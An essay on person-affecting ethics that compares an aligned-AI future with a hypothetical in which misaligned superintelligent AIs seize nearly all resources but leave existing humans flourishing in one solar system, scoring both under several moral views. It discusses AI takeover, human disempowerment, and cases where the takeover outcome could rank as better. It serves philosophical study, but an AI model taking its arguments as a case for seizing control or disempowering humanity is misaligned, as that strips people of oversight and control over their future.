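# Person-affecting ethics and AI outcomes that leave existing humans flourishing

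## The outcomes compared and the people counted

Person-affecting ethics is a family of views on which people who exist have a moral claim that merely possible people lack. On these views, it matters a great deal to improve an existing person's life, but nobody has a duty to create another happy person. Forecasts about artificial intelligence raise an unusual test case for them. Suppose AIs that are far more capable than any human, and that do not share human aims, take control of nearly everything within reach of Earth but leave the eight billion or so people now alive unharmed. These people keep the solar system permanently and thrive there, but humanity never acquires another star system.

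Humanity has lost almost everything it could have had in this outcome, yet it is hard to say what went wrong for the people alive today. The question is whether someone who counts only those people must judge it nearly as good as an outcome in which the AIs had been on humanity's side. The philosopher Nick Bostrom came close to this question in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), when he asked how good it would be for currently living people to get access to astronomical amounts of resources. He thought the answer was not obvious.

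### The aligned outcome and the protected domain

In the better case, the aligned outcome, superintelligent AI (AI well beyond human ability) serves people's interests, and humanity directs most of the resources it can reach. This would give each person more than safety and comfort. In the essay *Levels of Doom*, Nesov (2025) says biological humans would get the resources and freedom to become far more than human if they chose, with no hard ceiling on how much they could matter in the long run. They could think faster, move to a non-biological substrate, save states of their minds and run several instances at once. Those who preferred to stay ordinary humans would keep reasonable resources for doing so.

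In the protected domain, AIs that do not share human aims hold nearly everything, while existing people live safely and well on a small, permanent share, such as one solar system. In the domain with life extension, the AIs supply medicine that stops ageing. In the domain without life extension, people live comfortably and die at about the ages they do now. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes the average person alive today has about 40 years left without superintelligence. If rejuvenation medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, average remaining life would be about 1,400 years.

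People in the domain have lost power, but only in some senses of the word. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of loss:

- Incapacitation: people can no longer build flourishing lives, because they cannot get food and shelter, say, or form social connections.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation.
- Domination: AIs hold illegitimate power over what people do.

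The protected domain rules out incapacitation by stipulation and involves disenfranchisement almost by definition. Whether it involves domination is less clear. On one account that Bales discusses, the mere ability to control people illegitimately amounts to domination, even if nobody uses it, and AIs this powerful would plausibly have that ability. Someone who accepts that account can object on behalf of existing people, even if their lives are pleasant.

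The amount of matter that fits around one star is also limited, and Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) that a person confined to a small share of resources could never grow to the level of the AIs in charge. In the very distant future, when stars have burned out and usable energy is scarce everywhere, a small share would also limit how long anyone could live, so neither "permanent" nor "life extension" means forever here.

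The worst case on the scale is the immediate death of everyone, which serves as the zero point.

### Why many writers call the domain a catastrophe

Bostrom (2003) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The second condition can hold without anyone dying. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) give an example close to the protected domain, in which a misaligned superintelligence disempowers humanity, creates a future of almost no value, and conserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans have conserved giant pandas. They class this as an existential catastrophe. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) likewise counts both misaligned AI takeover and extinction among futures of roughly zero value.

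*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route to a similar outcome, in which humans keep considerable wealth in absolute terms while AIs come to command nearly all economic activity. The paper calls this relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues write that even if quality of life never fell below today's level, humanity would have lost an enormous part of its potential, because it could no longer direct economic resources towards the ends it chooses.

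All of these judgements depend on potential, most of which comes from people who do not exist yet. Bostrom supposes that about ten billion biological humans could live around an average star. The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly ten trillion stars. On those figures, one solar system would hold a ten-trillionth of the supercluster's possible population, and the supercluster is a small part of the reachable universe. Anyone who values outcomes by the number of good lives in them will see little difference between the protected domain and no future at all.

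Life in the domain need not be bleak. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argues that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible one could still be far better than the present world, and that the joy and freedom in it would be real. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit's forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might even be good from an impartial standpoint. He compares it to the decline of the aristocracy after the industrial revolution, which few people now regret. Nesov observes that many people already feel both powerless and fine, so they expect disempowerment to be about as good as the best future.

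Whatever the value of the protected domain, Nesov makes a serious argument that something like it is the default outcome. The argument starts from how humans treat animals. Preserving the species that people now push towards extinction tends to take a lot of resources, and farmed animals suffer because people want what farming produces. Neither condition would hold for humans under mature superintelligence. The AIs would have no use for people, so they would not harm them as a side effect of producing something valuable, and looking after them would take a trivial fraction of the available matter. A slight concern for human welfare would then be enough, and AIs might acquire one from training on human writing or from alignment efforts that only half succeed. Nesov compares humanity to an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which humans would probably not let die out if saving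 it were safe and took almost no resources. The same reasoning explains why humanity would get so little. Matter stays scarce even for a superintelligence, and giving humans a large share of the reachable galaxies would use up a great deal of it.

Readers of the essay doubted that AIs would spare humanity just because doing so would take few of their resources. One cited an analogy in which leaving Earth its sliver of sunlight is to the AIs what giving away a couple of dollars is to a billionaire; billionaires do not usually send strangers a couple of dollars. Nesov answered that humanity as a whole is a much more conspicuous cause than one stranger, and agreed that the argument fails unless the AIs care at least minimally. He also conceded that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and restart humanity later, at its convenience, from genetic data and internet archives.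 Humanity would have a future, but everyone now living would have died, so on a person-affecting view this would not be a protected domain.

### Which people count

Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, defines person-affecting views as those on which the moral weight of someone's welfare depends on that person's temporal or modal status, meaning whether they exist now, actually exist, or exist regardless of what anyone chooses. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote the slogan in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The main rival is the total view, on which an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, whoever has it.

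The total view and person-affecting views can differ sharply over which of two charities to fund. In Thornley's example, $4,500 given to the Against Malaria Foundation saves a child who goes on to live 70 more good years. The same sum given to the Nuclear Threat Initiative raises humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If humanity survives, a hundred quadrillion good lives follow, each about 70 years long. The second gift therefore adds ten lives, or 700 years, in expectation, which makes it much better on the total view. A defender of a person-affecting view can reply that the child exists whichever charity gets the money, while nearly all of those 700 years would go to people who might never exist.

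That reply often rests on two claims. The first is that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for some person. The second is that existing cannot be better for a person than not existing, since there would be nobody for whom non-existence was worse. Someone who holds both can conclude that the empty human galaxies of the protected domain contain no one who lost anything.

Person-affecting views disagree about whom to treat as extra, that is, whose welfare to discount. Imagine a girl who comes into existence in 2090 only if humanity gets the wider universe, and a boy who comes into existence in 2090 either way. The five main families, following Thornley's classification, would handle them like this:

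- On presentism, everyone who does not exist yet is extra, so both children are.
- On necessitarianism, people are extra if their existence depends on the choice. The girl is extra and the boy is not.
- On actualism, people are extra if they do not and never will exist in the actual world, so the girl's standing depends on what in fact happens.
- On comparativism, which takes outcomes two at a time, people are extra if they exist in only one of the two. Again that means the girl.
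- On harm-minimisation views, the aim is to minimise harm, understood as the amount by which someone's welfare falls short of what it could have been. The girl cannot suffer harm in an outcome where she does not exist.

The boy is more or less a fiction because, as Bostrom points out, any action with a significant effect on the future also changes which sperm fertilise which eggs. Two courses of action therefore typically lead to entirely separate sets of future people. The exceptions are those who are already fetuses or fertilised eggs. A change as large as the arrival of superintelligence would surely alter who else is born. For practical purposes, then, the necessary people (those who exist at some time whichever option someone chooses) are the existing people and those born in the next few months.

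Each family further divides, for instance, into soft views, which allow that creating a good enough life could justify making existing people worse off, and hard views, which do not. A more basic split concerns bad lives. Thornley imagines Nikita, who makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. On a symmetric view, the welfare of extra people does not matter, whether good or bad, so Nikita acted wrongly because she made existing people worse off for no benefit that counts. Most people would say she acted rightly, which is the main reason to prefer an asymmetric view. On that view, the bad lives of extra people count in full, but their good lives create no requirement to bring them about.

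Person-affecting views also differ on choices between creating one person and creating another. Suppose the choice is between Healthy, who would have a welfare level of 100, and Unhealthy, a different person, who would have a level of 1. Narrow views permit either, because neither child could complain of being worse off than they might have been. Wide views require creating Healthy, because they treat the two as counterparts, almost as if they were one person who could be better or worse off. Presentism is separate from this dispute because it determines who counts only by when they exist.

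### The share of value kept

"Nearly as good" needs a number attached to it. Let V stand for the value that a given moral view assigns to an outcome. Then

Share of value kept = (V(protected domain) − V(zero point)) ÷ (V(aligned outcome) − V(zero point)).

When the zero point is the immediate death of everyone, its value is 0 and the formula reduces to V(protected domain) ÷ V(aligned outcome).

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses gambles to define what it means for one future to be twice as good as another. The best future is more than twice as good as some other future if and only if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other future. Likewise, a share of 90 percent means that a 90 percent chance of the aligned outcome, with a 10 percent chance that everyone dies at once, is exactly as good as the protected domain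 for certain. A low share is a much bolder claim than it first sounds, because a share of 3 percent would make it worth giving up a guaranteed protected domain and accepting almost a 97 percent risk that everyone dies for a chance at the aligned outcome.

The answer also depends on the zero point. Immediate death and life without advanced AI are both natural choices, and they can give very different results. The table works through three cases. Those based on years use Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400, and they assume that a life's value depends only on the time left in it and that the aligned outcome offers nothing beyond the 1,400 years. The last case uses invented scores for someone who thinks an ordinary life already has most of the value of the best one.

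| Case | Aligned outcome | Protected domain | Life without advanced AI | Share, with death as zero | Share, with life without advanced AI as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years only, domain without life extension | 1,400 | 40 | 40 | 2.9% | 0% |
| Years only, domain with life extension | 1,400 | 1,400 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| Invented scores, small gains from AI | 100 | 95 | 90 | 95% | 50% |

The bottom row can mislead. A person who believes that extra years and resources add little to an already decent life will report that the protected domain keeps 95 percent of the value, but most of that value existed before any AI arrived. Aligned AI would have added ten points, and the domain supplies five of them, or 50 percent. Both percentages are correct, but the 95 is relevant to someone weighing the domain against a risk that everyone dies, and the 50 to someone who could also have had no superintelligence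 and wants to know how much of its promise the domain delivers.

If life without advanced AI is the zero point, the share can be negative when people in the domain live worse than they would have with no AI. On the total view, it could be negative even if no one in the domain is badly off. Nesov argues that humanity could delay superintelligence for about a thousand years and still end up with far more than a sliver of the universe. If "without advanced AI" means a delay like that, the comparison outcome eventually includes a vast number of good lives, and the protected domain is far worse by comparison. On a view that counts only people alive today, those later lives make no difference, but the delay itself still matters because hardly anyone now living would survive to the end of it.

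## The verdict when only existing or necessary people count

### The simple argument

For someone who counts only existing people, a short argument puts the protected domain close to the aligned outcome:

1. Everyone who counts survives in the protected domain.
2. Their lives there are nearly as long and nearly as good as in the aligned outcome.
3. Nobody outside the domain counts.
4. The people who count are the same in both outcomes.
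5. Therefore, the protected domain is nearly as good as the aligned outcome.

The conclusion follows if the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of the people who count. Each person's welfare is measured from the moment of the choice, so immediate death scores zero. If each of these people gets at least 95 percent of the welfare they would have had in the aligned outcome, the sum is also at least 95 percent of the aligned total. Giving extra weight to the worse off would not lower that percentage, because it makes the last few points of welfare in a good life count for less than the first ones. The sum leaves out wrongs that lower nobody's welfare, which a person who objects to living under illegitimate power would want to include.

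The first premise is true by stipulation, but it matters a good deal. If everyone now alive died at once and a new human population later filled the galaxies, the outcome would be close to the best possible on the total view but worth nothing on a view that counts only existing people.

In the domain without life extension, the second premise is doubtful. If aligned AI would stop ageing, people in this domain lose most of the years they could have had, so the premise holds only if those years would add little. In the domain with life extension, it is doubtful whether life would be "nearly as good", since that depends on whether a person could use a galaxy to live a much better life than one solar system allows. Nesov's case in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* for expecting AIs to look after humanity does not settle this, because it concerns the flourishing that AIs can secure with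 little sacrifice, which is whatever remains feasible within the resources they allot.

The fourth premise holds on presentism, because the same people are alive now whichever outcome follows, and it holds by definition on necessitarianism. It fails on actualism. As the philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in a seminar handout, *Week 3* (2015), an actualist's ranking of the options depends on which one is actually chosen. An actualist could therefore think that losing the galaxies would have been enormously bad in the aligned outcome, where they are not lost, but think the loss negligible in the protected domain.

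Person-affecting ethics enters the argument at the remaining premise, the third. That premise is a claim about value, and some people with person-affecting sympathies hold only a claim about duty. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen discusses a woman who can have a healthy, happy child or no child. He finds it plausible that the outcome with the child is better, but that she does nothing wrong by remaining childless. Someone who thinks this way about whole populations can deny any duty to fill the galaxies with people and still judge the protected domain far worse than the aligned outcome.

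### The same outcomes on the total view

Suppose that 8 billion existing people each have a welfare of 100 in the aligned outcome and 95 in the protected domain, and that another 10¹⁵ people have good lives in the aligned outcome only. The table gives total welfare without these additional people, with each of them at 100, and with each at 1, a level at which life is barely worth living.

| Who counts | Aligned outcome | Protected domain | Share of value kept |
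|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people only | 8 × 10¹¹ | 7.6 × 10¹¹ | 95% |
| Everyone, further lives at 100 | about 10¹⁷ | 7.6 × 10¹¹ | 0.00076% |
| Everyone, further lives at 1 | about 10¹⁵ | 7.6 × 10¹¹ | 0.076% |

In the second row, the five points that each existing person loses make up about one part in 2.5 million of the total loss. Someone who holds the total view would give up a guaranteed protected domain for any chance of the aligned outcome better than 1 in 130,000, even if everyone would die otherwise, while someone who counts only existing people would require a chance above 95 percent. The table leaves out later generations born in the domain, but the space around one star limits their number. The figure of 10¹⁵ is also small for this subject. Bostrom estimates that, if human minds could run on computers, each century of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster would mean the loss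 of about 10³⁸ lives.

Numbers like these also lead many people to want to keep merely possible lives out of the sum. In another of Thornley's examples, the present generation can raise the chance that humanity lasts a billion years by making its own wonderful lives barely worth living. The total view requires this sacrifice even if the chance rises by less than one in a million, whereas person-affecting views never require it.

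In a review of William MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023) defends leaving out the lives of people who may never exist. He argues that people on the other side of the world exist whatever anyone here decides, so others can help or harm them, while almost all the people of the far future are hypothetical. Since he does not think existence benefits anyone, he concludes that nobody can make the far future better for anyone in particular.

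### Why almost no future human is necessary

Plant thinks a particular person who will exist in the future should intuitively count just like a present one, so his objection doesn't depend on when people exist. This is closer to necessitarianism than to presentism, and the two have different motives. Greaves's handout describes the presentist as someone whose "moral club" consists of their contemporaries, whereas a necessitarian thinks morality is about how to treat whatever people there are anyway. They disagree about an example from Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, in which someone leaves broken glass in a wood and it cuts a child a hundred years later. The child does not count at the time of the careless act on strict presentism, but does on necessitarianism, provided the same child would have walked through the wood if the glass had not been there.

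That proviso is very hard to meet, because so many actions change which sperm fertilises which egg. Parfit thinks a difference of a few seconds is enough to do this, but to avoid controversy he relies on a weaker claim, that nobody conceived more than a month earlier or later would have been the same person. The weaker claim is sufficient because people marry different partners under different economic policies, or conceive at different times with the same ones, and the proportion of people who owe their existence to the chosen policy grows "like ripples in a pool". After a century or two, he thinks, everyone in the community would owe their existence to the choice of policy. He asks how many of his readers could say they would have been born if nobody had invented railways.

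Very small events can change which people are later born. During the British miners' strike of 1974, television closed down an hour early, and according to Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, this changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both walkers are in slightly different places and delay other people by a few seconds, and some of those people conceive a different child that evening as a result. Each different child affects later conceptions, so the number of changed identities grows with each generation. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) suggests that human choices may also change the identities of most wild animals born in the next century.

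Parfit thought that some choices don't affect which people will exist. In his example, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, the tank leaks two centuries later, and the people it kills would have existed anyway. Greaves's old lady example makes even this doubtful, since a technician who checks the tank gets home later. But Parfit's example still shows the importance of when two histories start to differ in ways that affect people's lives. If AIs took control of the universe so quietly that daily life on Earth went on exactly as it would have in the aligned outcome for fifty years, everyone born in those fifty years would be a necessary person. If anyone noticed the takeover, different people would start being conceived in the two outcomes within a day or so.

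A girl born in the domain thirty years after the takeover would therefore not have existed without it. She might wish that humanity had the galaxies, but she would not have been there to enjoy them. On both symmetric necessitarianism and presentism, neither what she misses nor her happiness counts for or against the domain. Once she exists, she counts in any later choice, such as whether to bargain with the AIs for a second star.

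Without life extension, everyone alive at the takeover will be dead a little over a century later. After that, nothing that happens in the domain affects the comparison, except through what those people wanted for their descendants. Apart from those wishes, this view oddly implies that a domain that lasts a billion years is no better than one whose people stop having children and die out in comfort. The domain's permanence matters only if existing people will live for a very long time.

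Who counts as necessary also depends on which other outcomes are possible. A case in Greaves's handout applies to the domain's children. In outcome A, one group of people has a welfare of 10 and a second group has 1. In outcome B, both groups have 9. In outcome C, only the first group exists. If all three are available, the second group is not necessary, and necessitarianism ranks A above B. Suppose the first group is the people alive at the takeover and the second is their children. As long as having no children is an option, this view ranks it better for the parents to gain one point each by leaving their children with 1 instead of 9. If C were not possible and the same children would be born in A and B, the children would be necessary, and B would rank above A if the groups were of similar size.

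The zero point for the share of value kept has a similar effect. If everyone dying immediately is a real option, the babies due in the next few months are not necessary either, so the necessary humans are exactly the existing ones.

### Aliens who exist whatever happens here

Beyond Earth, existing and necessary people may be very different groups. Nothing done here can affect a distant galaxy before light from here could reach it, so until then any aliens there will live and reproduce as they would have anyway. When the first influence arrives, perhaps billions of years from now, even stray radiation might change which aliens come into existence afterwards. But the aliens alive at that moment will exist whether humanity or the AIs took the universe. They are therefore necessary people, and Plant's reason for counting people on the other side of the world applies to them too.

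There could be a great many such aliens. Earth's influence spreads as a sphere, and after some billions of years it would be reaching hundreds of billions of new stars every century. If even a minority of alien civilisations have greatly extended their lives, many of those alive when the first radiation reaches them will still be alive when messages or ships follow. Humanity sends the ships in the aligned outcome, while the AIs send them in the protected domain. A strict necessitarian therefore has to care how the AIs would treat aliens, and the third premise is false if any such aliens exist.

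A small difference per alien could outweigh everything that happens to humans. Suppose, using the table's figures, that a trillion necessary aliens would each be one point worse off with the AIs than with humanity. Suppose also that the AIs would reach them and treat them the same way if everyone on Earth had died. The share of value kept then falls from 95 percent to about 42 percent. If each alien would instead be more than 0.04 points better off with the AIs, the protected domain is the better outcome.

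Nobody knows which outcome would be better for aliens. AIs that spare humanity out of a slight concern for intelligent beings might spare aliens for the same reason, though people with aligned AI might do more than spare them. Nobody knows whether there are aliens within reach, or how long they live, either. The stakes are still probably much lower than on the total view, because most of the aliens whom Earth's civilisation eventually affected would be born after first contact and so would be extra.

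A presentist can mostly set the argument aside, since almost none of the aliens who will be alive in a billion years are alive today. A necessitarian cannot dismiss it so easily. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* considers a rule on which people judge their options only by the populations that might exist in their causal future, the part of space and time they can affect. That rule would exclude aliens whom nothing from Earth will ever reach, but the argument does not concern those aliens.

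### AIs that already exist

The beings outside the domain may include AIs as well as aliens. If AIs with moral status exist when the choice is made, a presentist who leaves them out needs a reason other than that they do not exist. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), a literature review, found writers divided over whether artificial entities could ever be owed moral consideration and whether they should get it. One common test is whether a being can consciously suffer. On that test, the third premise is false if any AI at the time can feel anything, and is otherwise safe from this objection. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) rejects consciousness as the single foundation for such judgements.

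Even then, only AIs that exist at the time of the choice, or would exist either way, count. The minds that AIs later build to fill the galaxies don't count, however happy they are. This exclusion also protects humans. According to *Repugnance and replacement*, many consequentialist views, including many person-affecting ones, in principle endorse killing people against their will and replacing them with far better-off beings, but presentism and narrow necessitarianism do not.

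Counting existing AIs could push the verdict in either direction. The AIs that take over might have welfare and gain a great deal from controlling the universe. With the table's figures, humans lose a total of 4 × 10¹⁰ points in the protected domain, so if a billion AIs each gained more than 40 points, the domain would be better overall than the aligned outcome for those who count. But the new rulers might delete or rewrite any AIs that share human aims. It is also unclear how to count AIs. A company can run a million copies of one model at once, and if those copies make up a single subject, there may be too few AI subjects to outweigh eight billion people unless each gains an enormous amount.

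## The verdict when created bad lives also count

On a symmetric view, the minds that AIs later build to fill the galaxies count for nothing, even if they are miserable. Suppose the AIs outside the protected domain ran 10¹⁵ minds in constant agony because this was an efficient way to do some job. The domain would still keep 95 percent of the value. If preventing all of the agony took a thousandth of a point from each existing person, preventing it would be a mistake on this view, as it was for Thornley's Nikita.

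### The asymmetry

The usual response is to count the bad lives but still leave out the good ones. Philosophers call this principle the asymmetry. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) states it for choices that affect no one else: we ought not to create people who would certainly have bad lives, while creating people who would certainly have good ones is permissible but not required.

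It fits much ordinary practice. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) quotes an observation about road safety by the philosopher John Broome. The people saved by safer roads will have descendants, whose welfare will usually be much greater than that of the people saved, yet nobody counts the descendants' welfare when valuing road safety.

Thomas's principle is about duty. Frick states a separate principle about value, that a bad life makes the world worse but a good life does not make it better. Some defenders of the asymmetry don't make this claim about value. Thomas thinks the value of outcomes may well follow total welfare, even where this creates no requirement to act. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, offers a theory of right and wrong acts that does not cover the value of outcomes. Neither position supports ranking the domain close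 to the aligned outcome.

Frick also mentions weaker versions, on which there is some reason to create good lives but much less than there is to avoid creating bad ones. These do little to help the domain. If each new good life counted for only a thousandth of its welfare, the 10¹⁵ people with welfare of 100 in the aligned outcome would still add 10¹⁴ points, 125 times the total for existing people. The domain would keep less than 1 percent of the value. The two outcomes stay close only if the asymmetry holds at full strength, as a claim about value.

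### Why misery might count when happiness does not

Counting bad lives but not good ones can look ad hoc. If existence cannot benefit anyone because there would be nobody for whom non-existence was worse, then by the same reasoning it cannot harm anyone. Thornley points out that anyone who also thinks one outcome can be better than another only by being better for someone must conclude that creating a person with an awful life is no worse than creating no one. The claims that make person-affecting views attractive therefore lead to the symmetric version, and a defender of the asymmetry needs a further premise.

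Most defenders of the asymmetry appeal to complaints. In a talk on his paper, Thomas explains that someone created to live a bad life is in a sense a victim and has a complaint, while someone who would have been happy but is never created is not there to complain. Critics can reply that this only moves the asymmetry, because it doesn't explain why a miserable person's complaint counts against creating them while a happy person's gratitude doesn't count equally in favour. Pummer answers that many people find it natural to tie wrongness to complaints in particular. A drowning stranger whom nobody rescues has a complaint, which explains the duty to rescue them without appealing to making the world better. This seems a reasonable account of wrongness, but it gives no reason to think that a galaxy of happy people adds nothing of value.

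Roberts's theory, variabilism, makes the moral significance of a loss depend on where it occurs. The theory allows that a person who never exists may have lost something, but Roberts holds in *Scholarship*, a summary of her publications, that this loss has no moral significance. A loss matters fully if the person exists in the outcome where they incur it. A miserable person's loss therefore counts, because they exist in the outcome where they are worse off than if they had never existed. Roberts avoids the problem Thornley describes because she holds that existence can be better or worse for a person than non-existence. The rule gives the right answers, but it is hard to see why the location of a loss should matter so much, unless the reason is again that only people who exist can complain.

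*Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (Frick 2020) gives the most developed account, which blames the trouble on treating welfare as something to promote. Frick thinks reasons to give people welfare are conditional on those people existing, much as reasons to keep a promise depend on having made it. Nobody has a reason to make promises just to increase the number of kept promises, but there is a reason not to make one that is certain to be broken. Similarly, creating a miserable person violates a standard that applies to anyone who creates people, while creating nobody does not violate it.

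Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticize Frick's account but rate it as more plausible than earlier ones. A forum essay, *Against Conditional Beneficence*, argues that Frick treats two different distinctions as one when he contrasts reasons that concern states of the world with reasons that concern the people in them.

Other writers try to show that the asymmetry is one case of something more general. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, argues that there are moral reasons to prevent the bad but none to promote the good, whether or not anyone is creating people. This answers the charge of special pleading, but taken by itself it would also remove the reason to give existing people the galaxies, unless missing out on a better life counts as something bad. Nebel, in *Asymmetries in the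 Value of Existence*, starts from a different asymmetry, about early death, and uses the idea that some things are good only under some condition to explain how a miserable existence could be worse than none while a happy one is not better. Nebel aims only to show how this could be true.

The claim that creating bad lives is bad is the half of the asymmetry that matters most for minds outside the domain, and it is also the less disputed half. Frick observes that, with few exceptions, people who reject the asymmetry accept this claim and object only to ignoring the good lives. Suffering outside the domain counts on the total view and on every asymmetric view, and only a symmetric person-affecting view leaves it out.

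### Very hard, hard and soft views

Once bad lives count, a person-affecting view needs a rule for whether good lives can make up for them. Thornley uses four populations to distinguish the possible rules. A dash means the person does not exist, and g is the welfare of a good life, however high.

| Person | Population A | Population B | Population C | Population D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
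| Vivianne | – | g | g | g |
| Mana | – | – | −1 | – |

None of these views requires anyone to choose B over A, no matter how good Vivianne's life would be. The views differ over C, which adds Mana's slightly bad life to Vivianne's good one, and over D, where creating Vivianne makes Nicholas worse off.

- Very hard views forbid choosing C or D over A, even if Vivianne's life would be wonderful.
- Hard views permit C if her life is good enough, but never D.
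- Soft views permit both C and D if her life is good enough.

Thornley counts theories by Michael McDermott and Daniel Cohen as very hard, and theories by Mogensen and Pummer as soft. Thomas says many theorists are drawn to hard views, partly because someone who can either feed a starving child or create an additional happy one ought to feed the starving child. But he is also puzzled by them. If Vivianne's happiness can justify Mana's misery, he does not see why it could not justify a small loss to Nicholas.

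Very hard views face a more serious difficulty, because any large future will contain some bad lives and on these views no amount of happiness makes up for them. Thomas gives the example of a choice between creating nobody and creating three people, two with a welfare of 10 and one with −1. A very hard view requires creating nobody, and when applied to humanity as a whole, it can easily favour extinction.

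### Scoring the two outcomes

A very hard view is still the easiest to apply. We add up the welfare of existing people, then subtract the suffering of extra people whose lives are bad. With the figures used so far, existing people have 8 × 10¹¹ in the aligned outcome and 7.6 × 10¹¹ in the protected domain. Suppose that 10¹⁰ of the 10¹⁵ people in the wider aligned future have bad lives, each with a welfare of −10, perhaps because of incurable illness or unchecked cruelty. Subtracting their total of 10¹¹ leaves the aligned outcome with 7 × 10¹¹.

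If the AIs outside the domain feel nothing, the domain keeps its 7.6 × 10¹¹ and is the better outcome, with a share of value kept of 109 percent. Existing people are worse off in the domain, but fewer miserable people come into existence.

If the AIs instead create 10¹¹ minds with lives at −10, those minds subtract 10¹² and the domain scores −2.4 × 10¹¹. The two outcomes are equal when the AIs create 6 × 10⁹ such lives, since 7.6 × 10¹¹ − 6 × 10¹⁰ = 7 × 10¹¹. That is six such lives for every million people who could have lived in the aligned future.

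At −2.4 × 10¹¹, the domain is also worse than everyone dying immediately, if that leaves an empty universe with a value of zero. But if the same AIs killed everyone, they would presumably create the same miserable minds afterwards. Immediate death would then score −10¹², which is worse than the domain, and the share of value kept would be about 45 percent.

Bad lives could lower the aligned outcome's score too. If it contained 8 × 10¹⁰ bad lives at −10, about one in every 12,500 lives, its score would fall to zero, and any more bad lives would make it worse than an empty universe. Most people would take that as a reason to reject very hard views.

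Hard and soft views avoid this result by letting good lives offset bad ones. Thomas gives formulas for both. This section uses his formulas for narrow views, though he also builds wide versions, which match up different future people. Let N be the total welfare of necessary people in the aligned outcome minus the total in the domain. Let B and G be the same difference for extra people with bad lives and extra people with good lives, respectively.

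- Very hard: N + B
- Hard: N + (B offset by G)
- Soft: (N + B) offset by G

"Offset by G" means that G can move a number of the opposite sign toward zero, but not past it. If the number has the same sign as G, G has no effect. If the result is positive, one ought to choose the aligned outcome; if it is negative, one ought to choose the domain; and if it is zero, either is permissible.

In all three cases below, N is 4 × 10¹⁰ and the aligned future contains about 10¹⁵ good lives at 100, along with its 10¹⁰ bad ones.

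| Minds outside the domain | Very hard view | Hard view | Soft view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None that feel anything | Domain, by 6 × 10¹⁰ | Aligned, by 4 × 10¹⁰ | Either is permissible |
| 10¹¹ bad lives at −10, no good ones | Aligned, by 9.4 × 10¹¹ | Aligned, by 9.4 × 10¹¹ | Aligned, by 9.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 10¹¹ bad lives at −10, 2 × 10¹⁵ good ones at 100 | Aligned, by 9.4 × 10¹¹ | Aligned, by 4 × 10¹⁰ | Either is permissible |

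In the top row, on a hard view, the happy people in the aligned future offset the misery of the unhappy ones. That leaves only the 4 × 10¹⁰ points that existing people lose in the domain, so the comparison returns to 95 percent. On a soft view, the happy people make the aligned outcome permissible despite its bad lives but cannot make it required.

In the middle row, the views agree because the outside AIs create misery and nothing that could justify it. Humanity's good lives cannot justify the domain's bad ones, because those good lives exist only if people choose the aligned outcome. In the bottom row, the AIs create twice as many happy minds as humanity would have had, which also justifies the misery they create.

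Under these formulas, enough good lives can justify any bad one, even if each good life is barely worth living. Pummer thinks there are limits. He suspects that billions of very happy people could justify creating one person who suffers for 60 years, but that no number of barely happy people could. If so, a universe full of minds whose lives are barely worth living might not justify creating even a few terrible lives.

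### Uncertainty and the long term

Nobody choosing between these outcomes would know how many miserable minds the AIs would create. Thomas shows that the obvious way to extend a very hard view to such cases, minimising expected harm, has an extreme consequence. Suppose a woman, Eve, would have a welfare of 100 if created, unless a tossed coin landed on its edge, in which case her welfare would be −1. The rule forbids creating her, because it counts the tiny chance of a slightly bad life against doing so and gives no weight to the near certainty of a good one. For the same reason, it would make having almost any child wrong.

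Thomas's own method relies on three principles. Two choices should get the same verdict if they give each individual the same chances of the same combinations of welfare under each option. They should also get the same verdict if they affect the same number of people in the same ways in every possible state of the world, regardless of who those people are. And multiplying the number of people in every position by the same amount should not change the verdict. Thomas proves that, given these principles, a theory's verdicts about choices without uncertainty determine its verdicts about uncertain ones.

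The principles also link Eve's case to the group of three, two at 10 and one at −1. Suppose a lottery decides which of the three gets the bad life. Each then faces a gamble like Eve's, though with worse odds, and if the gamble is acceptable for one person, it is acceptable for three. Whatever the outcome, there are two good lives and one bad one. Anyone who accepts the principles and thinks it permissible to create someone with good prospects must therefore accept that good lives can justify bad ones in a group, which a very hard view rules out.

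The method replaces each total in the formulas above with its expected value. Suppose there is some chance that the outside AIs will create 10¹¹ minds with welfare −10, and that otherwise the AIs feel nothing. A 6 percent chance gives an expected 6 × 10⁹ such lives, the break-even number on the very hard view. Below 6 percent, that view requires the domain and the soft view permits either outcome. Above 6 percent, both views require the aligned outcome. The hard view requires the aligned outcome at any probability, because existing people are better off there and its good lives cancel out its bad ones.

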